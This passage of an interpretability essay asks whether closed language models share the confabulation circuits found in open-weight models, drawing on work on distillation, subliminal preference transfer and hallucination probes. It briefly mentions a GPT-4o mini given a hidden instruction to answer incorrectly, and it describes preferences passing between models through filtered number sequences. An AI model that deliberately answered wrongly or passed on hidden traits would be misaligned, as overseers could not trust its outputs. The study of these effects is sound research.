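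So models from four companies are overconfident in the same way, and selection for accuracy would push any system in that direction whatever its circuits. The evidence for this cause is indirect, because Kalai and colleagues show that guessing raises scores on most tests but not that any developer's model guesses for that reason. The pressure also doesn't produce uniform behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about half of the questions it didn't answer correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro on about 3%. The models ran on default settings, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but a difference this large suggests that each developer's training matters a great deal.

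The inequality for Claude 3.5 Haiku, *D* + *U* − *K* > *P*, helps to show why the same incentive need not produce the same circuit in different models. Post-training could make a model guess more, and so raise its benchmark score, by weakening the general push to abstain (*D*), strengthening the push to answer (*P*), or letting a familiar name suppress abstention more strongly (*K*).

Some evidence supports convergence. Nguyen and colleagues scaled up an intervention that shifts the balance towards abstention in ten open-weight models. At three times the normal strength, all ten wrongly committed to an answer less often, but the size of the effect varied widely. The rate fell from 35% to 14% in Phi-4 mini, but only from 43% to 41% in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. At a thousand times the normal strength, both Gemma models improved further, while the other eight returned to roughly their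 original rates. The models seem to respond to a similar kind of control, but in different ways.

### Shared falsehoods and shared gaps in the training data

Kalai and colleagues' theorem assumes error-free training data, but real data contain many errors. A model learns to predict text whether or not it is true, so any model that predicts web pages well will learn the false claims that many pages repeat, whether it has Gemma's architecture or Falcon-Mamba's. These misconceptions don't count as confabulation here, but they can inflate error agreement.

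Training data can also have gaps in common, and these gaps lead to confabulation. For example, two models might be asked 1,000 questions, 300 of them about facts that no web page mentions. Both models lack those 300 facts, and each independently lacks 100 of the other 700. Each model then lacks 400 facts, and about 314 of these are missing from both. If the gaps were unrelated, the overlap would be only about 160. The two models would often confabulate on the same questions just because their developers collected data from the same web.

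When models lack the same fact but haven't learned the same false answer, they should invent different answers, and they often do. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three were wrong. GPT-5 said "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund, and DeepSeek said "Perfect Guard Group Buy". In an earlier test, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout each gave a different false title for Kalai's dissertation. Models that shared a confabulation circuit should also invent different answers, so these examples don't favour either explanation.

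Some questions cause trouble for nearly every model. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on 270 coding prompts, many of which involve something that doesn't exist. Eleven prompts fooled all 17 models, and ten fooled none. The choice of prompt explained 34% of the variation in the results. Models went along with nonexistent packages for npm, the main JavaScript registry, 94% of the time, but with nonexistent Java functions only 33% of the time. The largest models had lower rates, but in the same order. One plausible reason is that public code mentions so many npm packages that an invented name looks normal. If so, the models share a weakness because they learned from similar code.

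Similar data may also produce similar internals. Kim, Garg and colleagues suggest this as an explanation for the correlated errors they measured. They cite work in which researchers translated one model's text representations into another's, and work that found consistent activations at similar depths in different networks. This is better evidence for shared features than for a shared algorithm. Usama and Chang's results suggest that models can encode a problem similarly and then process it differently.

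### Learning from another model's answers

Developers often use distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The student may learn from the teacher's text or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) cites Google's report on Gemma 2 as an example of training smaller models on a larger one's probabilities. This matters here because much of the evidence about an unfamiliarity signal comes from Gemma 2. If a developer distils an open-weight model from a closed one, the student may pick up the teacher's factual errors, and perhaps also its tendency to guess or abstain.

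Distillation might even create confabulation that the teacher doesn't have. A large teacher can correctly answer questions about facts that a small student never learned, and by imitating those answers, the student may learn to answer whether or not it has learned the fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and colleagues that is consistent with this, in which fine-tuning on new information at first reduced hallucination but later increased it.

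Models known to be related can make almost identical errors. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Meta built the vision model on the language model, so the two also share much of their internals. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, which have no publicly stated connection, agreed even more closely, on errors that covered about 22% of the test. Models that had only learned from similar text would be unlikely to agree that often. The scores can't show whether the cause was distillation, shared weights or something else.

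The type of copying matters for premise 4. A student that starts from the teacher's weights probably inherits the teacher's circuits, while a student that starts from different weights and learns only from the teacher's text has to learn its own way of producing similar answers. Outsiders can't tell from a high rate of error agreement which of these happened. The Clock and Pizza networks produced identical sums with different algorithms, which counts against a possible argument for convergence, that imitating a teacher closely enough forces the student to reproduce its algorithm.

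### Preferences passed on through numbers

Research on subliminal learning suggests that a common starting point matters. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love an animal and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any explicit reference to the animal, then fine-tuned a student on the numbers, and the student often acquired the preference. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud's team found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which OpenAI lets customers fine-tune, and also found it in the open-weight Qwen2.5 7B.

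Cloud and colleagues did not find that traits transferred between models that started from different random weights. Their theory explains why. If teacher and student start from the same weights, a small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in the direction the teacher's have already moved, even when the outputs are unrelated to the trait. The theory gives no such guarantee when the starting weights differ.

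Tang and colleagues showed in October 2026 that a common start helps a student pick up its teacher's preference but isn't necessary. They used small open models and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table gives the share of students that favoured the target animal more than any control did, and the size of their gain.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain in probability |
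|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

When students learned from the teacher's token probabilities instead of the numbers it generated, starting from the same model as the teacher gave no consistent advantage. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also notes that transfer can occur across models when the training prompts cover a wide range of meanings, although it is most consistent between models with the same origin.

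Two results from Tang and colleagues suggest that subliminal learning, in which one model passes a preference to another through numbers, is a poor test of whether the models have the same internals. First, models may not need much in common for transfer to succeed. When the researchers replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often each number appeared, Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, and OLMo students acquired 5% to 36%. Second, early in training, Pythia models passed on preferences only weakly even to exact copies of themselves, so a failed transfer between GPT and Claude models wouldn't imply that their internals differ.

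The table does give a reason for caution about fine details. If independently trained models stored a preference in closely matching ways, one might expect stronger transfer between them. But Tang and colleagues studied preferences for animals, trees and colours, mostly in a model with 160 million parameters. Their results don't show whether a tendency to guess would spread in the same way, or how a GPT model would respond to text from Claude.

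### Faulty questions and answer keys

Two models can appear to make the same mistake when a test's answer key is wrong and both give the true answer.

A few questions with wrong answer keys can distort the results. Suppose two models both fail 30 correctly keyed questions and choose the same wrong option on 10 of them, for an error agreement of 33%. If the test also has 15 questions with wrong keys, and both models give the true answer to each, these count as 15 more shared errors and the apparent agreement rises to 25 out of 45, or 56%. Two stronger models that both fail only 6 correctly keyed questions and agree on 2 of them also have an agreement of 33%, but the same 15 questions raise it to 17 out of 21, or 81%. Wrong keys can therefore make errors look more alike as models improve, which is the pattern Kim, Garg and colleagues found.

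Using a language model as the grader can have the opposite effect and hide some shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model acting as judge scores less accurate models too highly, especially those from its own developer, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. Four of the ten benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* use language models as graders.

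Tieman and Markou reduce the problem by calculating the chance level from other models' wrong answers. If every strong model gives the same supposedly wrong answer, the expected agreement is high, so agreement between the pair under test counts for little. This also removes evidence of a mechanism that all the models share, since the method can't distinguish a question that misleads every model from a circuit that every model has.

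Defective tests are the easiest of these explanations to rule out. A researcher who invents a disease or a basketball player knows that the only correct responses are to abstain or question the premise. A wrong answer key therefore can't explain Claude 3.5 Haiku's guess about Michael Batkin or Llama's list of symptoms for a nonexistent disorder.

### Rivals to a shared circuit and reasons for one

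Faulty test items are an alternative to a shared circuit as an explanation for similar errors. They can make two models appear to share an error when neither has made a mistake, and they would not lead the models to develop the same mechanism. Falsehoods repeated on many web pages are also mainly an alternative explanation, because a model needs only ordinary recall to repeat them.

The pressure from rare facts can explain similar confabulation rates without a common mechanism, as the lookup table demonstrates, but it also rewards every model for telling familiar names from unfamiliar ones. If models converge on any part of a confabulation circuit, it is most likely this familiarity signal. Overlapping training data could strengthen the tendency by making the same names familiar to every model. Scoring that rewards guessing is a weaker reason to expect convergence, because developers can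 raise a model's score through several different changes to the link between the familiarity signal and abstention.

Distillation can produce similar errors with or without shared circuits. A student model trained on a teacher's outputs can learn the same false answers but compute them differently. If the student is also built from the teacher's weights, it can keep the teacher's circuits. Circuits shared in this way are little evidence that a model from an unrelated developer has them too.

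The kind of similarity observed therefore matters for premise 4. Similar rates of invention, or failures on the same obscure questions, are likely with or without a common circuit, so they are weak evidence for one. It would be stronger evidence if models confabulated about moderately famous people but abstained about unknown ones, as Haiku did with Karpathy and Batkin. The pressure from rare facts alone doesn't predict that difference, because it applies to any missing fact, whether or not the name is familiar (see "What can be inferred without access to weights").

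## What can be inferred without access to weights

Models with different circuits would often have similar error rates, so outsiders need evidence that they would expect from a shared circuit but not from other causes. They can use an open-weight model to predict a closed one's errors, study an open-weight model from the same developer, question the closed model repeatedly, or design questions around a circuit that researchers have already found. The table lists the strongest sense of sharing that each method can support.

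| Method | What researchers examine | Strongest sense of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate model | Whether an open-weight model's confidence or activations predict a closed model's errors | Same behaviour |
| Open-weight relative | The internals of a model from the same developer | Any sense, but only for the relative itself |
| Repeated sampling and follow-up questions | How a closed model's answers vary, and what it replies when asked about them | Same behaviour |
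| Familiarity test | Whether familiar names lead a closed model to invent more | Same algorithm |

### Borrowing another model's confidence

In 2023, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 did not expose their token probabilities, so users could only ask the models how confident they were in an answer. In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) used Llama 2 70B as a surrogate. They gave Llama and the closed models the same multiple-choice questions from 12 datasets, on subjects such as medicine, law and physics. They kept each closed model's answer, but used the probability Llama assigned to its own answer as the confidence score.

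Each source of confidence was scored by ranking the questions from highest to lowest confidence, then averaging the closed model's accuracy on the top 1%, the top 2% and so on up to 100%. A random ranking scores the same as the model's overall accuracy.

| Source of confidence | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 73.5% | 65.5% |
| The model's own stated confidence | 80.5% | 73.5% |
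| Llama 2 70B | 82.1% | 76.3% |
| Stated confidence and Llama combined | 83.4% | 77.2% |

Llama's probabilities ranked GPT-4's answers better than GPT-4's stated confidence did, but that confidence was easy to beat because it was 0.9 on half of the questions, which left those questions tied. When Shrivastava and colleagues used Llama's probabilities only to break such ties, the score rose from 80.5% to 83.0%, most of the way to the score of the best combination. On AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, Llama's probabilities scored only 0.66 for GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.65 for GPT-4's stated confidence.

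Llama's input didn't include GPT-4's answers, so its confidence depended only on the question. If GPT-4 had answered a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, Llama would have given both answers the same score. The method therefore can't detect anything about GPT-4's state when it confabulates. Shrivastava and colleagues offer a simpler explanation: Llama is good at identifying difficult questions even when it can't answer them. In support, they found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama was a better surrogate than the 13-billion-parameter one, and that the questions it answered correctly overlapped more with those GPT-4 answered correctly (a correlation of 0.39, against 0.19).

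### Whether surrogates only detect hard questions

If two models are both right or both wrong on 80% of questions, someone who has seen only the first model's results can predict the second's with 80% accuracy, even if the two models work in completely different ways.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested whether a model predicts its own success better than other models do. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict, from the question alone, whether each model would answer it correctly. Neither had a noticeable advantage in predicting its own results. When the input also included the answer being judged, Qwen predicted both models' results better than Llama did, apparently because it had learned more of the correct answers.

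A small model trained on the records of eight other models predicted whether Gemma 3 27B would answer correctly with 83.6% accuracy, compared with 79.6% when it was trained only on Gemma's record. Xiao and colleagues conclude that predicting correctness is a skill that models learn from track records, with little help from introspection. If so, a successful surrogate shows little more than that two models have difficulty with the same questions.

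Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this more strictly in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained linear probes to predict whether Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 9B would answer a question correctly, using either that model's own activations or another model's. On complete sets of factual questions, another model's activations worked about as well for two of the three models. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of those questions, which could have hidden any information found only in a model's own activations.

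When the same probes were scored only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't, each model's own activations predicted its success better than the other model's did. This held for all three models and all three factual datasets, but not for mathematics problems. The factual advantage was small, between 0.015 and 0.034 AUROC averaged over layers, in a version of the test that also used activations from the larger Qwen3 32B for comparison. It appeared roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the layers and grew from there, as one would expect if it came from facts stored in that particular model.

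The objection is therefore mostly right. Surrogates predict errors largely because models struggle with the same questions. But each model also has some private information about whether it can retrieve a fact, and a confabulation circuit would have to act on such information. A surrogate study of a GPT or Claude model could use Ashuach and colleagues' filter, which needs only graded answers. Shrivastava and colleagues' scores cover all questions, including those both models fail.

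Ashuach and colleagues also removed the syntax from the questions, leaving only names and nouns. Much of the predictive power on factual questions remained, which means much of the signal comes from how familiar the concepts are. This doesn't settle whether the models share circuits, because every model may track familiarity in a similar way, or the same names may be common in every developer's training data.

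### Open models that read another model's answers

More recent surrogates use the answer as well as the question. The work closest to confabulation is *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), in which five open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families wrote long answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet, using web search, labeled as invented any that it could not verify. The researchers then trained a detector inside each model on that model's own text and ran it on text from the other four.

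The detectors transferred well to text from other models, with AUROCs typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the roughly 0.9 they scored on their own model's text. Obeso and colleagues infer that the detectors mostly pick up signs of factuality that don't depend on which model wrote the text.

This could mean that models share an internal response to unfamiliar names. But the detector measures a response in the model that reads the text, which may differ from whatever led another model to write it. Detectors in larger models did better, and every detector did worse on text from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that larger models state true facts that a smaller reader can't verify, which is consistent with the reader comparing the text with its own knowledge. A detector in Llama, run on a GPT model's text, could show that Llama doesn't recognise a citation, but not why GPT invented it.

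To build the detectors in this comparison, the researchers trained small additions to the reader's weights as well as a linear probe, and those additions may have created part of the response. The labels were also imperfect. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%.

None of the five models was closed. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) included a closed model, GPT-4, in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*. They took its answers from RAGTruth, a dataset of text that six models wrote from supplied information. They fed each source and answer to an open-weight model, then trained a classifier on measurements of its activations to detect answers that departed from the source. The classifier's AUROC on GPT-4's answers was 0.85 with either Gemma 2 9B or Qwen2.5 7B as the open-weight model.

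That figure is impressive but has little to do with confabulation, because GPT-4 had the necessary information in front of it. Singh and colleagues measured feature importance in one part of the classifier, and more than 88% of it came from how the reader's attention was distributed over the source document, which a question about an obscure person doesn't have. The classifier also used the score from a separate hallucination detector, so the result can't be attributed entirely to the reader's activations. Singh and colleagues argue that hallucination depends on how well an answer matches its source, whichever model wrote it. On that view, the method doesn't require the reader to resemble GPT-4.

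Another model's activations can even be more useful for locating a confabulation than those of the model that wrote it. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) tried to locate the token where a false passage begins. On text from SmolLM2, a small open-weight model, they did better with Gemma 2 2B's activations than with SmolLM2's own (0.47 against 0.36 on a scale where chance is 0.02). Gemma may have done better simply because it is more capable, so they also ran SmolLM2 on text from the larger Mistral 7B. SmolLM2's best score was slightly higher than Mistral's, at 0.24 against 0.22. But the test contained only 57 tokens that began a false passage, Gupta and Buscaldi ran it once, and two of the five types of classifier favoured Mistral.

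If one model detects false passages in a text better than the model that wrote it, the clues must be in the text or in the first model's own knowledge, and they may be specific to one dataset. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that activation-based detectors often fail to transfer between tasks or datasets, including RAGTruth. A surrogate can therefore help flag false passages from GPT or Claude without providing evidence about their circuits.

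### Open-weight relatives of closed models

An open-weight model from the same developer might be a better guide. OpenAI released two, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, and said that techniques from its internal models, including o3, had informed their training. Google describes Gemma as built from the same research and technology as Gemini. Both companies describe shared methods here, but neither says that its open models started from a closed model's weights. Similar training methods make a similar circuit more likely, whereas copied weights would nearly guarantee one.

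OpenAI's own figures show a difference in behaviour between its open-weight and closed models, though the comparison is not very stable. On PersonQA, a test of facts about people, OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss lists false-answer rates of 49% for the 120b model and 53% for the 20b model, compared with 36% for the closed o4-mini. OpenAI says it expected the higher rates because smaller models have less world knowledge. Four months earlier, however, it had reported a rate of 48% for o4-mini on the same test, almost the same as gpt-oss-120b.

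Even a stable gap might mean only that gpt-oss lacks more facts. Researchers would need to compare how often the two models abstain on facts that both lack.

In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 Pro abstained on only about 3% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. In Kazei's, Gemma 2 2B abstained on more than a third of the recent-events questions it didn't answer correctly. Because the tests differ, and the models are from different generations and differ greatly in size, these figures can't show whether Google's open and closed models handle missing knowledge differently. They do show that Gemini's tendency to abstain shouldn't be inferred from Gemma's.

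Open-weight relatives are more useful for making predictions. A researcher could find an unknown-name direction in gpt-oss, learn which kinds of question make it fail, and ask a closed GPT model the same kinds of question. If the prediction failed, gpt-oss would be a poor guide to that GPT model. If it succeeded, the researcher would still have to consider whether an unrelated model, such as Qwen, would have predicted the result equally well.

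### Repeated sampling and follow-up questions

Researchers can also question a closed model. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, divides text-only methods into those that ask a model to state its confidence and those that compare several of its answers. Semantic entropy belongs to the second group and was developed by Farquhar and colleagues to measure how much the answers vary in meaning.

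Different mechanisms can produce the same entropy score. Suppose a model is asked ten times when a bridge opened and answers "1963" five times and "1965" five times. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = 0.69, whether the model learned both dates from web pages that disagree or stored only a rough period and is guessing the year.

Low semantic entropy scores are just as ambiguous, because ten abstentions score zero, and so do ten identical answers, whether true or false. Semantic entropy therefore indicates whether the model has a settled answer, while a confabulation circuit governs whether the model responds when it has none.

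Sampling also misses information that the activations contain. For long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, Obeso and colleagues' version of semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.87 for a linear probe. On short trivia questions, the figures were 0.81 and 0.95. Part of the gap may exist because the probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples, while semantic entropy used none.

Token probabilities, where a developer provides them, are not enough on their own to make up for the lack of access to weights. Kazei found that Qwen3-1.7B gave its tokens an average probability of about 0.90 in correct answers and 0.86 in the rest, with heavy overlap. Its abstentions were among its highest-probability text because their wording was easy for the model to predict.

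Asking about an answer can reveal more than repeating the question. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, asked a model about 50 yes-or-no questions after each answer, such as whether it could explain the answer. The probability of "yes" for each question became one number in a list:

*z*(*j*) = *P*("yes" | question, answer, follow-up *j*)

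A linear classifier used lists of the model's replies to follow-up questions to learn which answers were correct. The replies only had to differ between correct and incorrect answers, and did not have to be honest or relevant. One follow-up question was whether the model's responses were free from bias.

On school mathematics problems, the classifier's AUROC was 0.73 for GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.55 for semantic entropy. For GPT-3.5, the advantage was much smaller (0.77 against 0.75). On factual questions, the method often did better than classifiers that used the activations of open-weight Llama 3 models. Sam and colleagues show that when an interface hides token probabilities, researchers can estimate them by asking each follow-up question many times.

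These results make follow-up questions a promising way to detect confabulation in closed models, but they are only weak evidence about circuits. The classifier finds a statistical pattern in the replies, and a model could produce that pattern by retrieving the fact again, judging how plausible its answer sounds, or recognising a type of question it often fails. Sam and colleagues could also tell models apart by their replies, but replies can differ even when the weights are the same. They were 93% accurate at distinguishing the normal GPT-4o mini from a version given a hidden instruction to answer incorrectly.

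Training the classifier on an open-weight model's replies and then applying it to a GPT model's replies would be more informative. If it still identified the false answers, the two models would be similar in how they respond to their own errors as well as in which errors they make. That would be a closer match than error agreement alone, but still only in behaviour.

### A test based on the Haiku circuit

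To infer which algorithm a closed model uses, researchers need questions that would get different answers from models using different algorithms. In the circuit found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, recognising a name suppresses abstention even if the model lacks the requested fact, as when it was asked about Andrej Karpathy's papers. A model with the same algorithm should therefore confabulate more about familiar people than about unfamiliar ones, even when it lacks the requested fact about both. A model that abstains based on whether it has retrieved the fact should confabulate about both groups equally often.

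A suitable fact is one that has never been online. For example, researchers could recruit 200 well-known academics and 200 obscure ones who confirm that their undergraduate dissertation titles have never been published. They would then ask the closed model for each title, with web search off and the same instructions and reasoning setting each time.

The test also needs questions that the model can answer. Models rarely store a fact about someone whose name they don't recognise, so researchers could supply the title earlier in the prompt for both groups. This isn't the same as knowledge from training, but it would reveal whether the model avoids discussing obscure people for some other reason, such as privacy. The table shows what a result in favour of the Haiku circuit might look like. **The numbers are invented.**

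| Name | Title available to the model | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Yes | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Unfamiliar | Yes | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| Familiar | No | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Unfamiliar | No | 0% | 15% | 85% |

When the title is unavailable, the model invents one for 60% of the familiar academics and 15% of the unfamiliar ones. With 200 people in each group, the standard error of the 45-point gap is

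√(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.15 × 0.85/200) = 0.043

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 37 to 53 points. In the terms used for Haiku, a familiar name has reduced *U* and increased *K*, and abstention has become less likely. If the model had instead invented titles for 40% of each group, name familiarity would not seem to matter.

The gap could have other causes. A familiar name suggests a research field, which makes a plausible title easier to invent. That would strengthen the push to answer (*P*) without suppressing abstention (*K*). Researchers could reduce this problem by repeating the test with a fact that is no easier to guess for a famous person, such as the day of the month the person submitted the dissertation. They should also match the two groups for the length and language of their names, because otherwise the wording of the question could predict the result, as in Kazei's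 question-only baselines.

Researchers also need to check that the facts are equally unknown to the model for both groups. They could tell the model to guess every time and count how often it is right. For both groups, it should score close to zero on dissertation titles and about 1 in 30 on the day of the month. If it did better on famous people, it would have some relevant information about them, and the comparison would no longer be between two groups of unknown facts.

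No published study of a closed model seems to have crossed these two factors. Lindsey and colleagues' questions about Josh Batson and Karpathy have the right form, but there is only one of each kind, and the researchers who chose them could see the model's internals. Kazei's benchmark is larger. Qwen3-1.7B failed about 102 questions on obscure older facts and never abstained on them, while it abstained on 147 of the 393 recent-events questions it failed. This resembles the predicted pattern, because the model confabulated when the subject was more likely to be in its training data. However, nearly every recent-events question names a year, and Kazei thinks this cue triggered the abstentions. The benchmark also doesn't vary the familiarity of a name while keeping the rest of the question the same.

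The test would be worth running on open-weight models before closed ones. In Gemma 2, researchers could measure the gap between familiar and unfamiliar names, remove the unknown-name direction and measure the gap again. If it shrank, that would be evidence that the test is sensitive to the mechanism. If it didn't, a large gap in a GPT model would be much harder to interpret.

### From test results to probabilities

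Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change one's mind. In terms of odds, it is

new odds = old odds × *P*(result | shared mechanism) / *P*(result | different mechanisms)

Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a GPT model shares a confabulation mechanism with Gemma and Llama. The researcher considers similar errors 90% likely if the mechanism is shared and 60% likely if it isn't. Finding similar errors multiplies the odds of a shared mechanism by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, from 1 to 1 to 1.5 to 1, which raises the probability to 60%.

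If the familiarity test then succeeds, and success was 80% likely with a shared mechanism and 20% likely without one, the odds of a shared mechanism become 1.5 × 4 = 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. This result moves the estimate further than the similar errors did because different mechanisms would seldom produce it, even though a shared mechanism is slightly less likely to produce it than to produce similar errors.

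These percentages are assumptions, and the conclusion also depends on the starting point:

| Starting probability | After finding similar errors | If the familiarity test then succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 60% | 9% |
| 50% | 60% | 86% | 27% |
| 80% | 86% | 96% | 60% |

The calculation also assumes that, once one knows whether the mechanism is shared, neither result makes the other more likely. This may not hold, because models trained on much the same web pages might make similar errors and also learn, through different mechanisms, to answer more readily about famous people. If similar errors raised the chance of a successful familiarity test under different mechanisms from 20% to 40%, the second result would only double the odds that the mechanism is shared, and the final probability would be 75% instead of 86%.

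The 20% is the hardest number to justify because "different mechanisms" covers every alternative, including those nobody has thought of. Researchers could estimate it by running the familiarity test on open-weight models and using interventions to find out which have the circuit. If most models without the circuit also showed the gap, the test would provide almost no evidence. Even a good estimate from small open-weight models might not apply to a much larger GPT, Claude or Gemini model.

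At best, the 86% applies to a shared algorithm, described in broad terms. Recognising a name makes the model more likely to answer, whether or not it has the fact. Two models could both do this with different attention heads, in different layers, and with one familiarity feature or several. As long as the algorithm is the same, they would respond to the test in the same way:

*P*(result | same algorithm, same components) = *P*(result | same algorithm, different components)

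The result is equally likely whether or not the components match, so it doesn't change the odds that they do, and more tests of this kind wouldn't either. Outputs can help distinguish algorithms that produce different outputs, but they can't show which neurons produced them. For example, the Clock and Pizza networks can be distinguished by their scores for numbers on opposite sides of a circle.
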